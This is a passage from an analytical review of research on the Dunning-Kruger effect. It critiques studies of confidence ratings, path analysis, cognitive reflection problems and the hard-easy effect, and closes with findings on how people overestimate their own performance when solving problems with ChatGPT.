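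Less skilled people overestimated themselves more and were worse at telling their hits from their misses. Both results fit the dual-burden account, but a statistical model suggested that the poor judgement explained little of the overestimation. In a second study, the researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone succeeded about equally often. Skilled people were still better at judging their attempts, but the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. This counts against the dual-burden account, because if unskilled people overestimate themselves by taking misses for hits, they should still overestimate themselves when they miss about as often as everyone else. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that differences in metacognition can contribute to the pattern but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

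Pointing at dots is closer to the sports that Kruger and Dunning exempted from their account than to grammar or logic, though.

### Ninety puzzles with a rating after each

In 2022, McIntosh and colleagues moved on to reasoning. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. The 151 participants were current or former university students, mostly from Edinburgh. They first did 48 pattern puzzles without rating their answers, as a measure of skill. They then did another 90, rating each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Each puzzle had two answer options, and its pattern vanished after 17 seconds.

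At the end, participants estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (a perfect result). The Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared in both estimates. Skill on the 48 puzzles correlated at −0.57 with the error in estimated rank and at −0.43 with the error in estimated score.

Participants placed themselves at the 58th percentile on average, so low scorers overestimated their percentile by more than high scorers underestimated theirs, as in 1999. But they estimated their score at 62 on average, when the actual average was 78, so good solvers made the larger errors about scores. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that participants had not allowed for how much they improved with practice after the first 48 puzzles.

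The ratings gave three measures of metacognition, which the researchers correlated with performance (*d′*) on the same 90 puzzles.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Weak solvers were much worse than strong solvers at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they used the information they had about as well. So the weaker reading of the dual-burden account holds for these puzzles, but the study does not support the stronger one.

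Random errors in *d′*, the denominator of efficiency, push efficiency's correlation with *d′* downwards, which could hide a real deficit in low scorers. But those errors can't have this effect on efficiency's correlation with skill on the separate 48 puzzles, which was −0.12. McIntosh and colleagues also removed six people with extremely high efficiency, all of them weak performers, which if anything made the remaining weak performers look less efficient. More seriously, 90 answers measure one person's efficiency rather imprecisely, and imprecision shrinks correlations. The result is good evidence against a large deficit in low scorers but can't rule out a small one.

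The weak solvers' lack of sensitivity came mainly from doubting their right answers, whereas the dual-burden account says that weak solvers trust their wrong ones. Average ratings for wrong answers were below 2.5 at every skill level, but strong solvers were far more confident than weak ones in their right answers. The weak solvers' doubts were reasonable, since someone who is nearly guessing between two options gets many answers right by luck.

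### The path analysis

McIntosh and colleagues then asked which differences between skilled and unskilled people produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. They used *path analysis*, which splits the link between two variables into routes through other variables. Skill might affect estimation error through performance on the 90 puzzles or through any of the three metacognitive measures. The strength of each route is the product of its two links. For example, if the link between skill and performance is 0.75 and the link between performance and estimation error is −0.9, the route through performance has a strength of about −0.68.

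A negative route contributes to the pattern, and a positive one weakens it. The researchers first fitted a model with all four routes, then dropped those that were not statistically significant.

| | Error in rank, all routes | Error in rank, reduced | Error in score, all routes | Error in score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through performance | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Through metacognition | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
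| Total | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

In three of the four models, performance produces the pattern and metacognition slightly weakens it. This weakening is plausible because weak solvers gave lower ratings. If people who give lower ratings also give lower estimates of their overall result, weak solvers will overestimate themselves less. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their data refute the dual-burden account and fit the noise-plus-bias account.

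The third column is much less clear. Neither route is significant, and the two are nearly equal in strength. When the researchers dropped efficiency and bias from this model, the route through sensitivity changed from −0.11 to 0.15. This change of sign suggests that the model can't separate its variables well. Any two of performance, sensitivity and efficiency nearly determine the third, because meta-*d′* equals efficiency times *d′*, and *d′* ranked people almost exactly as their scores did.

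A deeper problem is that performance is part of the outcome. Suppose people's estimates follow the rule

estimate = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × sensitivity

Subtracting performance from both sides gives

estimation error = *a* + (*b* − 1) × performance + *c* × sensitivity

The effect of performance is negative whenever *b* is below 1, though this holds only approximately for McIntosh and colleagues' model because they used ranks. The strong route through performance therefore shows that estimates rise too slowly with scores, which proponents of both accounts already accept and are trying to explain.

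McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge the subtraction and regard it as the reason for the pattern. Their finding about metacognition doesn't depend on the subtraction, which leaves *c* unchanged. But *c* shows only whether more sensitive people give higher or lower estimates in general, and poor sensitivity could reduce *b*. People who can't tell which of their answers are right may fall back on a standard guess, so the weak solvers among them would overestimate themselves and the strong ones would underestimate themselves. These errors could cancel out in *c*, and the pattern would then appear in the model as an effect of performance. The data are public, so this could be tested with a model in which the effect of performance depends on sensitivity.

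The researchers also compared their reduced models with a simpler one that kept only the route through performance. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which, like the BIC, is lower for better models, fell from 5,633 to 2,748 for errors in rank and from 4,291 to 2,858 for errors in score. The researchers called the improvement decisive but noted that they had not originally planned this comparison.

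But the AIC can only compare models of the same data, and these models contain different variables. The AIC includes a penalty for how badly the model predicts each variable that depends on another, including sensitivity and bias, so removing one of these variables also removes its penalty. Removing a column of random ranks for 150 people, for example, would lower the AIC by roughly 1,500. In these comparisons the AIC fell by about 1,440 for each variable removed, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from having fewer variables to predict. A fair comparison would keep every variable in the model and set the routes through metacognition to zero.

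The path analysis alone doesn't refute the dual-burden account. The second pointing study is stronger evidence against it because the researchers equalised people's success instead of relying on a model to separate success from judgement.

### Less confident than whom?

In the 2022 ratings, weak solvers reported less confidence than strong solvers, even when right and wrong answers counted equally. This too seems to contradict the popular idea that incompetent people are full of confidence. McIntosh and colleagues say that weak solvers were less confident "just as they should be" and were not overconfident.

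Low scorers can be less confident than high scorers and still be overconfident. Suppose one person gets 55% of answers right and is 75% sure on average, while another gets 95% right and is 93% sure. The first person is 18 points less confident than the second but still overconfident by 20 points. Low scorers avoid overconfidence only if their average confidence is no higher than their own success rate, regardless of how confident high scorers are.

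Low scorers appeared overconfident when they rated their answers. The weakest solvers were barely better than chance, so an ideal rating would have been close to 1, but they averaged about 2.3. The best solvers got nearly everything right and averaged close to 4, as they should. Average confidence therefore rose only a little over half as much as the difference in accuracy seemed to warrant. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like the classic Dunning-Kruger effect, but offer two arguments against that interpretation.

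One possibility is that people don't use the bottom of the scale for guesses. They may think a rating of 1 means they are confident the answer is wrong, just as 4 means they are confident it is right, and so rate a guess nearer the middle. This is plausible, especially since the instructions asked participants to use the full range of the scale. Someone who guessed throughout and followed that instruction would have averaged well above 1.

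The meaning of 2.3 depends on how people interpreted the scale. The table is based on the assumptions that the steps of the scale are equal and that a weak solver gets 53% right.

| What people take the scale to mean | 2.3 as a probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 is a guess (50%), 4 is certainty | 72% | Overconfident by 19 points |
| 2 is a guess (50%), 4 is certainty | 58% | Overconfident by 5 points |
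| 1 is certainly wrong (0%), 4 is certainty | 43% | Underconfident by 10 points |

The last reading can't be quite right, since a probability below 50% makes no sense with two options. But people may use the scale loosely, and we can't tell from the data which row is closest.

McIntosh and colleagues also compare weak solvers with the best solvers, whose confidence ratings averaged about 2.3 too when they were wrong. They infer that people give this rating when a problem is too hard for them, and conclude that weak solvers were right to give the same rating because most of the problems were too hard for them.

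This benchmark looks at confidence among wrong answers, but a rating should be judged by how often the answers given that rating are right. Suppose a strong solver gets 84 of the 90 puzzles right and gives a rating of 2 to 18 answers, including all six errors. She is then right on 12 of those 18 answers, or 67%. If a 2 is appropriate for those answers, it is too high for a weak solver who gives every answer a 2 and is right about half the time.

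The claim also rests on few people. The average participant scored 78 on a scale where 0 was chance, which corresponds to about 89% of the puzzles right, so only a small number can have been close to guessing. The study shows that weak solvers had some idea that they were doing worse than others. It can't show whether they were also overconfident, because judging that requires probabilities and the confidence scale had none.

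### Viruses and vaccines

Commentators often use the Dunning-Kruger effect to explain why people reject vaccines, arguing that those who know least believe they know best. Dunning cites a 2018 survey of 1,300 Americans in which about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least. McIntosh and colleagues object that the survey's knowledge test included a question on the discredited link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Anyone who believes in the link is likely to oppose the vaccine, so the question measures attitudes to the vaccine as well as knowledge.

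In their own study, published in October 2026, they measured knowledge and attitudes separately. In January 2022, 537 British adults responded to statements about Covid-19 that measured their scepticism about the official account of the pandemic. The participants then answered 30 true-or-false questions on viruses, vaccines and probability. Two of the false statements were that antibiotics can kill viruses and that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads after four tails in a row. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a four-level scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident".

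More sceptical people knew somewhat less, with a drop of 12.5 percentage points on the test between complete acceptance of the official account and neutrality. But people who knew less also gave lower confidence ratings. Metacognitive bias correlated at 0.26 with knowledge and at −0.12 with scepticism, so sceptics were slightly less confident about these questions than other people.

This counts against the idea that sceptics have an unusually high opinion of their scientific knowledge. The link is very weak, though, and only 21 of the 537 people scored on the sceptical side of neutral, so the study provides little evidence about committed opponents of vaccination. It also measured confidence about biology and probability, not about vaccines, and someone may be unsure whether red blood cells belong to the immune system but still be certain that vaccines are dangerous.

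The ratings don't rule out overconfidence among those who knew least. The fitted line rises from an average rating of 2.0 at the lowest score, 28%, to 2.7 at the highest, 97%. Someone who scored 50%, no better than chance, would average about 2.2, slightly above "a little confident". This scale has an obvious choice for a guess, "not at all confident", so it is harder to argue that people had to rate their guesses in the middle.

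People who choose sensibly between "true" and "false" must think each answer at least 50% likely to be right, whatever words they use to rate their confidence. If they score 28%, they are overconfident by at least 22 percentage points. Scores that low were presumably rare, and they reflect bad luck as well as mistaken beliefs, but they show that people can give low confidence ratings and still be overconfident.

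McIntosh and colleagues also reinterpret *Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise in the Era of COVID-19* (Claessens and colleagues, 2021). Its 2,487 participants took a quiz on the disease and rated their own knowledge. Their self-ratings averaged 6.9 out of 10 and were unrelated to actual knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues discuss 2,043 hospital visitors from the study, and report that the bottom quarter got about 35% of the quiz right and the top quarter about 55%. Because self-ratings stayed at about 7 out of 10 regardless of score, the bottom quarter look badly deluded and the top quarter fairly realistic.

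The visitors also rated their certainty after each question on a four-point scale, and the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best. McIntosh and colleagues take this as a sign that the least knowledgeable did not really overestimate their knowledge, which again goes too far because we don't know how uncertain they should have been. The comparison does show that people can know something about the quality of their answers that a single overall rating misses. The overall question was also a poor match for the quiz, because a person who rates their knowledge of Covid-19 at 7 out of 10 isn't predicting that they will answer 70% of a set of difficult questions correctly.

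### What percentages show

Researchers who ask for confidence as a percentage often find that low scorers are overconfident, as Ehrlinger and colleagues did at the gun club. Dunning reports that he and his colleagues also replicated the original effect when they asked people how likely each of their answers to financial questions was to be right. The effect was strongest among people with a systematic misconception about the task. McIntosh and colleagues accept that people who follow a wrong rule may have low competence and high confidence, but regard them as special cases.

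A large German survey appears to give a more general result. Gabriel and Bitsch (2026), in *Do opinion leaders know more?*, asked 2,022 adults whether nine statements about agriculture were true, and how sure they were of each answer, from 50% ("I have to guess") to 100%. On average, people were 70% sure and 64% right. Average confidence was between 66% and 74% at every score from 22% to 89%. The lowest scorers were therefore overconfident by more than 40 percentage points, while the highest scorers were underconfident by at least 15. Knowledge correlated at only 0.07 with confidence, but at −0.78 with overconfidence.

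The second correlation adds nothing to the first, because overconfidence is again calculated partly from the score. Even if confidence had been unrelated to knowledge, the spread of the scores (a standard deviation of 14.8 points) and of overconfidence (19 points) would have produced a correlation of −0.78. Gabriel and Bitsch see a small peak in confidence among people who got 44% right as resembling the early part of the popular "Dunning-Kruger curve", but they rightly add that the range is too narrow to support firm conclusions.

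A more basic problem is that scores on nine questions depend heavily on luck. Based on the percentage who got each statement right, if all 2,022 people had been equally knowledgeable, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 15.4 points, slightly more than the 14.8 points the survey found. Some real differences may be hidden, because people who tend to answer "true" gain on the true statements and lose on the false ones, which narrows the spread. But most of those who got only two right were probably unluckier than the rest and not much more ignorant, so we would not expect them to be less confident.

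The survey is better evidence about people in general. Respondents were well calibrated on the true statements but overconfident by 14 points on the false ones. On the two hardest statements, one of which was that a German farmer can now feed more than 1,000 people, fewer than half were right, yet average confidence was above 65%. Confidence can also depend on things other than knowledge. People who saw themselves as opinion leaders on food and farming were 77% sure of their answers, compared with 64% for those at the other end of that scale, but the two groups were equally accurate.

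The choice of questions matters here because agricultural experts wrote the statements and deliberately made five of them false. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, note that researchers can create overconfidence by picking tricky or unusual items, on which a rule of thumb that usually works will fail. Overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural set, such as pairs of cities.

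Winman and colleagues designed their own questions with this in mind and gave them to 213 people from Uppsala, Sweden. Participants chose "true" or "false" and then stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. A separate test measured their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Highly numerate people were well calibrated and were not overconfident on average, while overconfidence was related to low numeracy. Because the numeracy test was separate, luck on the true-or-false questions can't have put people in the wrong group. That makes this a better test than the German survey or the gun club, though it measured general skill with numbers rather than skill at the questions themselves.

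The explanation that Winman and colleagues tested has nothing to do with failing to notice errors. They suggest that less numerate people perceive the percentage scale unevenly, so that 50%, 60% and 70% seem almost the same to them. In their formula, a stated probability *p* feels like

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the person perceives the scale correctly. If *k* is 0.5, a stated 80% feels like 67%, so someone who feels 67% sure will say 80%. This person may know quite well which answers are doubtful and still be 13 points overconfident.

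This is a particular problem for studies of quantitative skill, because the people who score worst may also be the worst at handling percentages. Part of their measured overconfidence could then come from misunderstanding the scale. Researchers could check this by giving low scorers a few tasks with known odds, such as drawing a red ball from a bag, and seeing what percentages they state. If they say 80% when the chance is 67%, researchers could correct their other ratings accordingly.

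The two kinds of rating are compatible. Low scorers can be less sure of their answers than high scorers and still be too sure, because confidence rises more slowly than accuracy. In the best of these studies, confidence does rise with accuracy, so low scorers have some sense of how badly they are doing. The percentages suggest that their confidence is often too high. However, only one of these studies measured skill separately from the rated answers, and because it measured numeracy, its result may partly reflect trouble with the scale.

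### Confidence in one's own estimate

People who overestimate themselves may also suspect that their estimate is unreliable. To find out, some researchers ask people to rate how confident they are in their own estimate, which is called a *second-order judgement*. *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 study by Händel and Fritzsche that collected these ratings both for single questions and for the whole test. Low performers overestimated themselves but were less confident in their estimates than high performers were. A later reanalysis found that low performers' confidence hardly depended on how accurate their estimates were.

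Coutinho and colleagues studied 653 students in the United Arab Emirates who had just finished a 20-question quiz. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average but thought they had scored 71. They rated their confidence in that estimate at 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the top quarter. Within the bottom quarter, students whose estimates were further from the truth were more confident in them, while in the top quarter such students were less confident. The researchers take this as support for the claim that people's ability to judge their own knowledge depends partly on how much they know.

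The same behaviour in both groups could produce these opposite results. In every quarter, students who gave higher estimates were more confident in them. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter had overestimated their score, so a higher estimate usually meant a larger error. Students in the top quarter underestimated themselves slightly on average, so a higher estimate often meant a smaller error. The most optimistic students in the bottom quarter plainly didn't realise how far off they were. The most optimistic students in the top quarter may have been no more perceptive, but their optimism happened to be justified.

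## When are people sure of a wrong quantitative answer?

How sure people are of a wrong answer depends a lot on how they got it. People who don't know how to solve a problem and guess usually doubt their answer, but people who apply a wrong rule get an answer as easily as if the rule were correct, so it feels right.

Suppose Greta, Hugo and Ida take a test of 20 open questions. Each gets ten right and is 90% sure of every right answer. Greta's errors are all guesses, and she is 10% sure of each. Hugo's errors all come from wrong rules, and he is 90% sure of each. Ida makes five errors of each kind.

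| | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Area under the type 2 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 10 guesses | 50% | 0 points | 1 |
| Ida | 5 guesses, 5 from wrong rules | 70% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| Hugo | 10 from wrong rules | 90% | 40 points | 0.5 |

All three have the same score, but Greta can find all her errors and Hugo can't find any of his. Low scorers on a test will look aware of their errors if they mostly guess, and unaware if they mostly follow wrong rules.

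### The bat and the ball

The *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short problems, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

About 65% of people typically say that the ball costs 10 cents, as Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2017) report in *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning*. But the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so it would then cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20 instead of the $1.10 given in the problem. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

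The people who say 10 cents aren't guessing. *Adieu Bias* describes a version in which a park contains 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. The correct equation is 100 + 2*x* = 140, which gives 20 children, but people seem to solve 100 + *x* = 140 and answer 40, treating "100 more adults than children" as "100 adults". Psychologists call this *attribute substitution*, which *Slower is not always better* explains as assessing something easier instead of what one needs to assess.

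The dual-burden account doesn't fit this problem well. In Kruger and Dunning's training experiment, students needed a lesson in logic before they could recognise their errors. But anyone who can add $1.10 and 10 cents can see that 10 cents is wrong. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, most educated university students still give that answer, so they fail to use knowledge they already have.

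A confidence rating can show whether they suspect anything. Someone who answers 10 cents and is 95% sure has noticed nothing wrong, while someone who gives the same answer and is 50% sure has some doubt, even if they can't say why. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 2013 study by De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, who collected such ratings. People who gave the tempting answer were about 82% sure of it. On a control version, where the answer that comes to mind is correct, people were 97% sure. (If the bat simply cost $1.00, for example, the ball really would cost 10 cents.)

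People were far too confident in the wrong answer, but less confident than they were in an easy right one. They may have dimly sensed their error, or the original problem's more complicated wording may lower confidence even among people who solve it. Comparing the confidence of people who answered 10 cents with that of people who answered 5 cents would help separate these explanations. The average may also hide large differences between people. If four fifths of them were 97% sure and the rest 22% sure, the average would be 82%, but most people would have had no more doubt than on the control problem.

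### Do people count the tempting answers as correct?

Pennycook and colleagues gave eight newer problems of the same type to 183 people recruited online. In one, a farmer had 15 sheep and all but eight died, and participants had to say how many were left. The answer is eight, but seven comes to mind first. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had got right. They did not rate their confidence in each answer.

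On average, participants estimated that they had 5.6 answers right, but they had 3.9. The 50 people with two or fewer right answers averaged 1.4 but estimated 4.8. The 22 people with exactly seven right estimated 6.4. Pennycook and colleagues argue that regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because the low scorers overestimated by much more than the high scorers underestimated.

But the noise-plus-bias account predicts this imbalance. A straight line calculated from the published averages, spreads and correlation predicts that someone with 1.4 right answers will estimate 4.9, and someone with seven will estimate 6.4. The participants' actual estimates were almost exactly the same, so the results can be explained without assuming that low scorers have any special lack of insight.

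A second study, with 341 people, found the same pattern and added a separate set of 16 reasoning problems. Overestimation on the first eight problems correlated at −0.68 with the score on those problems but only at −0.15 with the score on the separate set. The second correlation is weaker partly because bad luck on the eight problems both lowers the score on them and raises overestimation, but doesn't affect the score on the separate set. It is also weaker because the two sets measure partly different abilities. It was still statistically significant, so people who reasoned less well overestimated themselves slightly more.

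Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguished two kinds of error to find out whether the tempting answers were responsible. An intuitive error is the tempting answer, such as 10 cents, and a non-intuitive error is any other wrong answer. They gave seven problems to 169 female students in Abu Dhabi, then asked them to estimate their total score. On average, the students got 1.8 right and estimated 4.9. They made an average of 3.2 intuitive errors and about 2.0 others. The 70 lowest scorers averaged 0.6 right answers and estimated 4.8.

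Each intuitive error went with 1.00 points of extra overestimation, and each non-intuitive error with 0.84 points. Coutinho and colleagues conclude that intuitive errors contribute more to overconfidence. However, the errors are already part of the overestimate:

overestimate = estimate − (7 − intuitive errors − other errors)

We should compare the two results with 1, the amount each error would add to the overestimate if students never noticed an error and gave the same estimate however many they made. Each error would add 0 if they noticed every one and lowered their estimate by one each time. On average, an intuitive error didn't lower a student's estimate at all, and a non-intuitive error lowered it by only 0.16. That reduction could be due to chance, since its standard error is 0.09.

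This supports the idea that intuitive errors feel right, but it is little evidence that students doubted their other wrong answers. Some of those errors may have come from different wrong rules. Students may also have doubted particular answers without lowering their overall estimate, which ratings after each answer would have shown.

Coutinho and colleagues also report that intuitive errors predicted overestimation among low performers but not among high performers. The evidence for this difference is weak because the top group had only 12 students. Adding the next group brought the number to 49, but everyone in that added group got exactly three answers right. For them, one more intuitive error always meant one fewer error of the other kind, so their data alone can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

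Coutinho and colleagues' proposed explanation is *answer fluency*, the speed and ease with which an answer comes to mind. They cite experiments by Thompson and colleagues in which people gave their first answer to a reasoning problem and rated how right it felt. Faster answers felt more right, whether or not they were correct. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that low performers rely more on this feeling, but they measured neither response times nor confidence in single answers, so their study doesn't test this directly.

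### Death rates and drug trials

Wrong rules also affect how people interpret health statistics. *Confidence in COVID problem solving* (Scheibe, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from March 2020. In its figures, flu had caused 22,000 deaths in 36 million cases, a death rate of about 0.06%, and Covid-19 had caused 9,318 deaths in 227,743 cases, a rate of about 4.1%. Someone who compared only the numbers of deaths might conclude that flu was more dangerous. This mistake is an instance of *whole number bias*, the habit of treating ratios as if they were whole numbers.

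Scheibe and colleagues analysed data from 1,297 adults who solved problems of this kind and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Some participants, chosen at random, then studied a worked example with a step-by-step solution. Afterwards they solved more problems correctly than the control group and were more confident.

In the Wason training experiment, students who had done badly lowered their estimates after being taught, because they were judging answers they had already given. Here people were judging new answers, so it made sense for those who had learned the method to be more confident. But a lesson can also make people surer of answers that are still wrong. Scheibe and colleagues point out that instruction without practice or feedback may raise confidence more than it should.

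With or without the lesson, people who got a problem right were more confident, on average, than people who got it wrong. But this doesn't show that individuals could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, because people who are good at mathematics may be more confident about everything. Confidence before the lesson was also related to how good people thought they were at fractions and percentages, and to how anxious mathematics made them.

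Even highly educated people can neglect the size of a group. Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, studied 5,408 people in the Netherlands, many of whom had graduate degrees. Most came to the study through a newspaper article about statistics. In one problem, 80 of 800 people who did not take a drug died after a heart attack, compared with 16 of 100 who took it. The death rate is 10% without the drug and 16% with it, but someone who compares only 80 with 16 will think the drug works.

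Participants also took the Berlin Numeracy Test, a short and fairly difficult test of statistical reasoning. Those who scored higher were less overconfident, even after the researchers controlled for education, age and gender. As in Winman and colleagues' study, the numeracy test was separate from the problems on which participants rated their confidence.

But Ghazal and colleagues used only one or two problems per topic. If a problem misleads most people who are bad with numbers and few who are good with them, the first group will be more overconfident even if both groups are equally sure of their answers. The finding is therefore good evidence that numerate people's confidence is better justified, but not that they are better at sensing when they are wrong.

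Ghazal and colleagues also cite a 2003 study in which 70% of participants said they were good with numbers, yet only 2% of those people answered three numeracy questions correctly. But as with the general self-ratings of Covid-19 knowledge, people who say they are good with numbers aren't predicting a high score on a particular test.

### Are weak pupils more confident than strong ones?

In *When competence and confidence are at odds*, Yang Hansen, Thorsen and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 11,800 third- and fourth-grade pupils in Estonia, Finland, Norway, Portugal, Serbia and Sweden. The pupils solved 12 or 14 mathematics problems and rated their confidence on a four-point scale after each one.

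In every country, pupils with higher scores were reported to be less confident, with correlations ranging from −0.48 to −0.68. Taken at face value, this is the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the worst performers are more confident than the best. But when adults rated their confidence on pattern puzzles and questions about viruses, weaker performers were less confident.

The result is hard to believe. Yang Hansen and colleagues themselves cite research in which more confident pupils did better at mathematics, with confidence accounting for about 45% of the variance in performance (a correlation of about 0.67). The weakest fifth of pupils in the new study also generally had a low opinion of their mathematical ability, so it would be odd if they were the most confident in their answers. Portuguese pupils supposedly had the highest confidence in their answers and the lowest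 opinion of their ability.

All this would make sense if high numbers on the confidence scale meant low confidence. The correlations would then be between 0.48 and 0.68, much like those in earlier research. This is only a guess, but checking the original ratings could settle it. Until someone does, the study is poor evidence that weak pupils are more confident than strong ones.

Even if the coding is correct, the study can't show how many pupils were overconfident, because Yang Hansen and colleagues converted both scores and ratings to scales with an average of zero. A pupil whose confidence is higher than their score on these scales is more confident than we would expect from their place in the group, but not necessarily overconfident. If every pupil had been overconfident by the same amount, the conversion would have hidden it.

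### Do low scorers just face a harder test?

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) traces this *hard-easy effect* to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977. The effect concerns how people judge their own success. The pattern can reverse when people judge how they rank against others. For example, Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that people ranked themselves low on a hard quiz.

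A problem that is easy for a strong student may be hard for a weak one, so the Dunning-Kruger pattern could just be the hard-easy effect. Suppose everyone's confidence equals 40% plus half their chance of being right, and a strong and a weak student take a test with equal numbers of easier and harder problems.

| | Chance of being right | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student, easier problems | 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
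| Strong student, harder problems | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Weak student, easier problems | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Weak student, harder problems | 25% | 52.5% | 27.5 points |

Over the whole test, the strong student is overconfident by about 1 point and the weak student by about 19. But on problems where they have the same chance of success, they are equally overconfident. The overall gap arises because more of the problems are hard for the weak student, not because she has a special deficit.

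Lévy-Garboua and colleagues found that people solving anagrams for money were underconfident about an easy first level and overconfident about the much harder later ones. Less able people were more overconfident. The 410 participants stated their chances of passing each level before and during the task, so these were predictions about a whole level, not ratings of single answers.

The levels were harder for some solvers than for others. Everyone got the same first level, and 98% of the fastest third of solvers passed it, compared with 74% of the slowest third. Of those who went on to the second level, about 47% of the fastest group passed, compared with about 9% of the slowest.

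Lévy-Garboua and colleagues explain both effects by how people deal with doubt. People who expect to succeed think of reasons they might fail and lower their estimate, while people who expect to fail do the reverse. Confidence therefore changes less than the real chance of success, as in the table.

To find out whether low scorers have an additional problem, we can give people of different skill questions that they are equally likely to get right. When McIntosh and colleagues did this with pointing at dots, the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. The method would be worth trying with mathematics, but questions with equal success rates may not feel equally hard. One student may get 60% right because she is often unsure, and another because he confidently uses a rule that works 60% of the time. Their equal success rates wouldn't explain why only the second student is sure of his wrong answers.

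### Which questions the researcher picks

Winman and colleagues note that researchers can create overconfidence by picking questions on which a usually reliable rule of thumb fails. The choice of questions can even create a hard-easy effect among people who are well calibrated. Suppose a rule of thumb gives the right answer to 75 out of 100 typical questions, and people are 75% sure of all their answers. Because most people use the rule, 90% of people are right on each question where it works and 30% are right on each question where it fails. Their confidence is therefore too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones.

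| | Number of questions | Right answers | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule works | 75 | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Rule fails | 25 | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| All questions | 100 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

People's confidence is exactly right for the whole set of questions. A researcher who splits the questions into easy and hard by how many people got them right will still find a large hard-easy effect. People look badly calibrated only because the researcher sorted the questions by something they couldn't know when answering.

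The Cognitive Reflection Test is an extreme case because it uses problems chosen because the first answer to come to mind is wrong. This makes it useful for studying confident errors but unsuitable for measuring how overconfident people are in everyday arithmetic, where the first answer may usually be right.

The limits of the confidence scale also contribute to the hard-easy effect, just as the limits of the score scale contribute to the Dunning-Kruger pattern. When nobody gets a question right, confidence can only be too high, and the reverse is true when everyone gets it right. But this can't explain why people were 82% sure that the ball cost 10 cents, because that rating is far above the bottom of the scale.

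### Solving problems with an AI assistant

People who use an AI assistant have to judge its reasoning as well as their own. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 20 problems from the American law school admission test to 452 people, 245 of whom had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on every problem. The AI users got an average of 13.3 right but estimated that they had got 17.1, while the others got 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by nearly four problems, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about equally poorly in the two groups, with an area under the type 2 curve of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026)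 likewise found no significant difference in this area between a condition without AI and four other conditions. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that AI eliminated the Dunning-Kruger effect, but "reduced" would be more accurate, because the bottom quarter of AI users still overestimated themselves more than the top quarter did. The pattern may have weakened partly because ChatGPT made people's scores more alike. It averaged 13.65 on its own, and most participants in an earlier study with the same problems described relying on it heavily. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues from this and related research that AI weakens the connection between the quality of people's work and their understanding of it, rather than simply amplifying the Dunning-Kruger effect.
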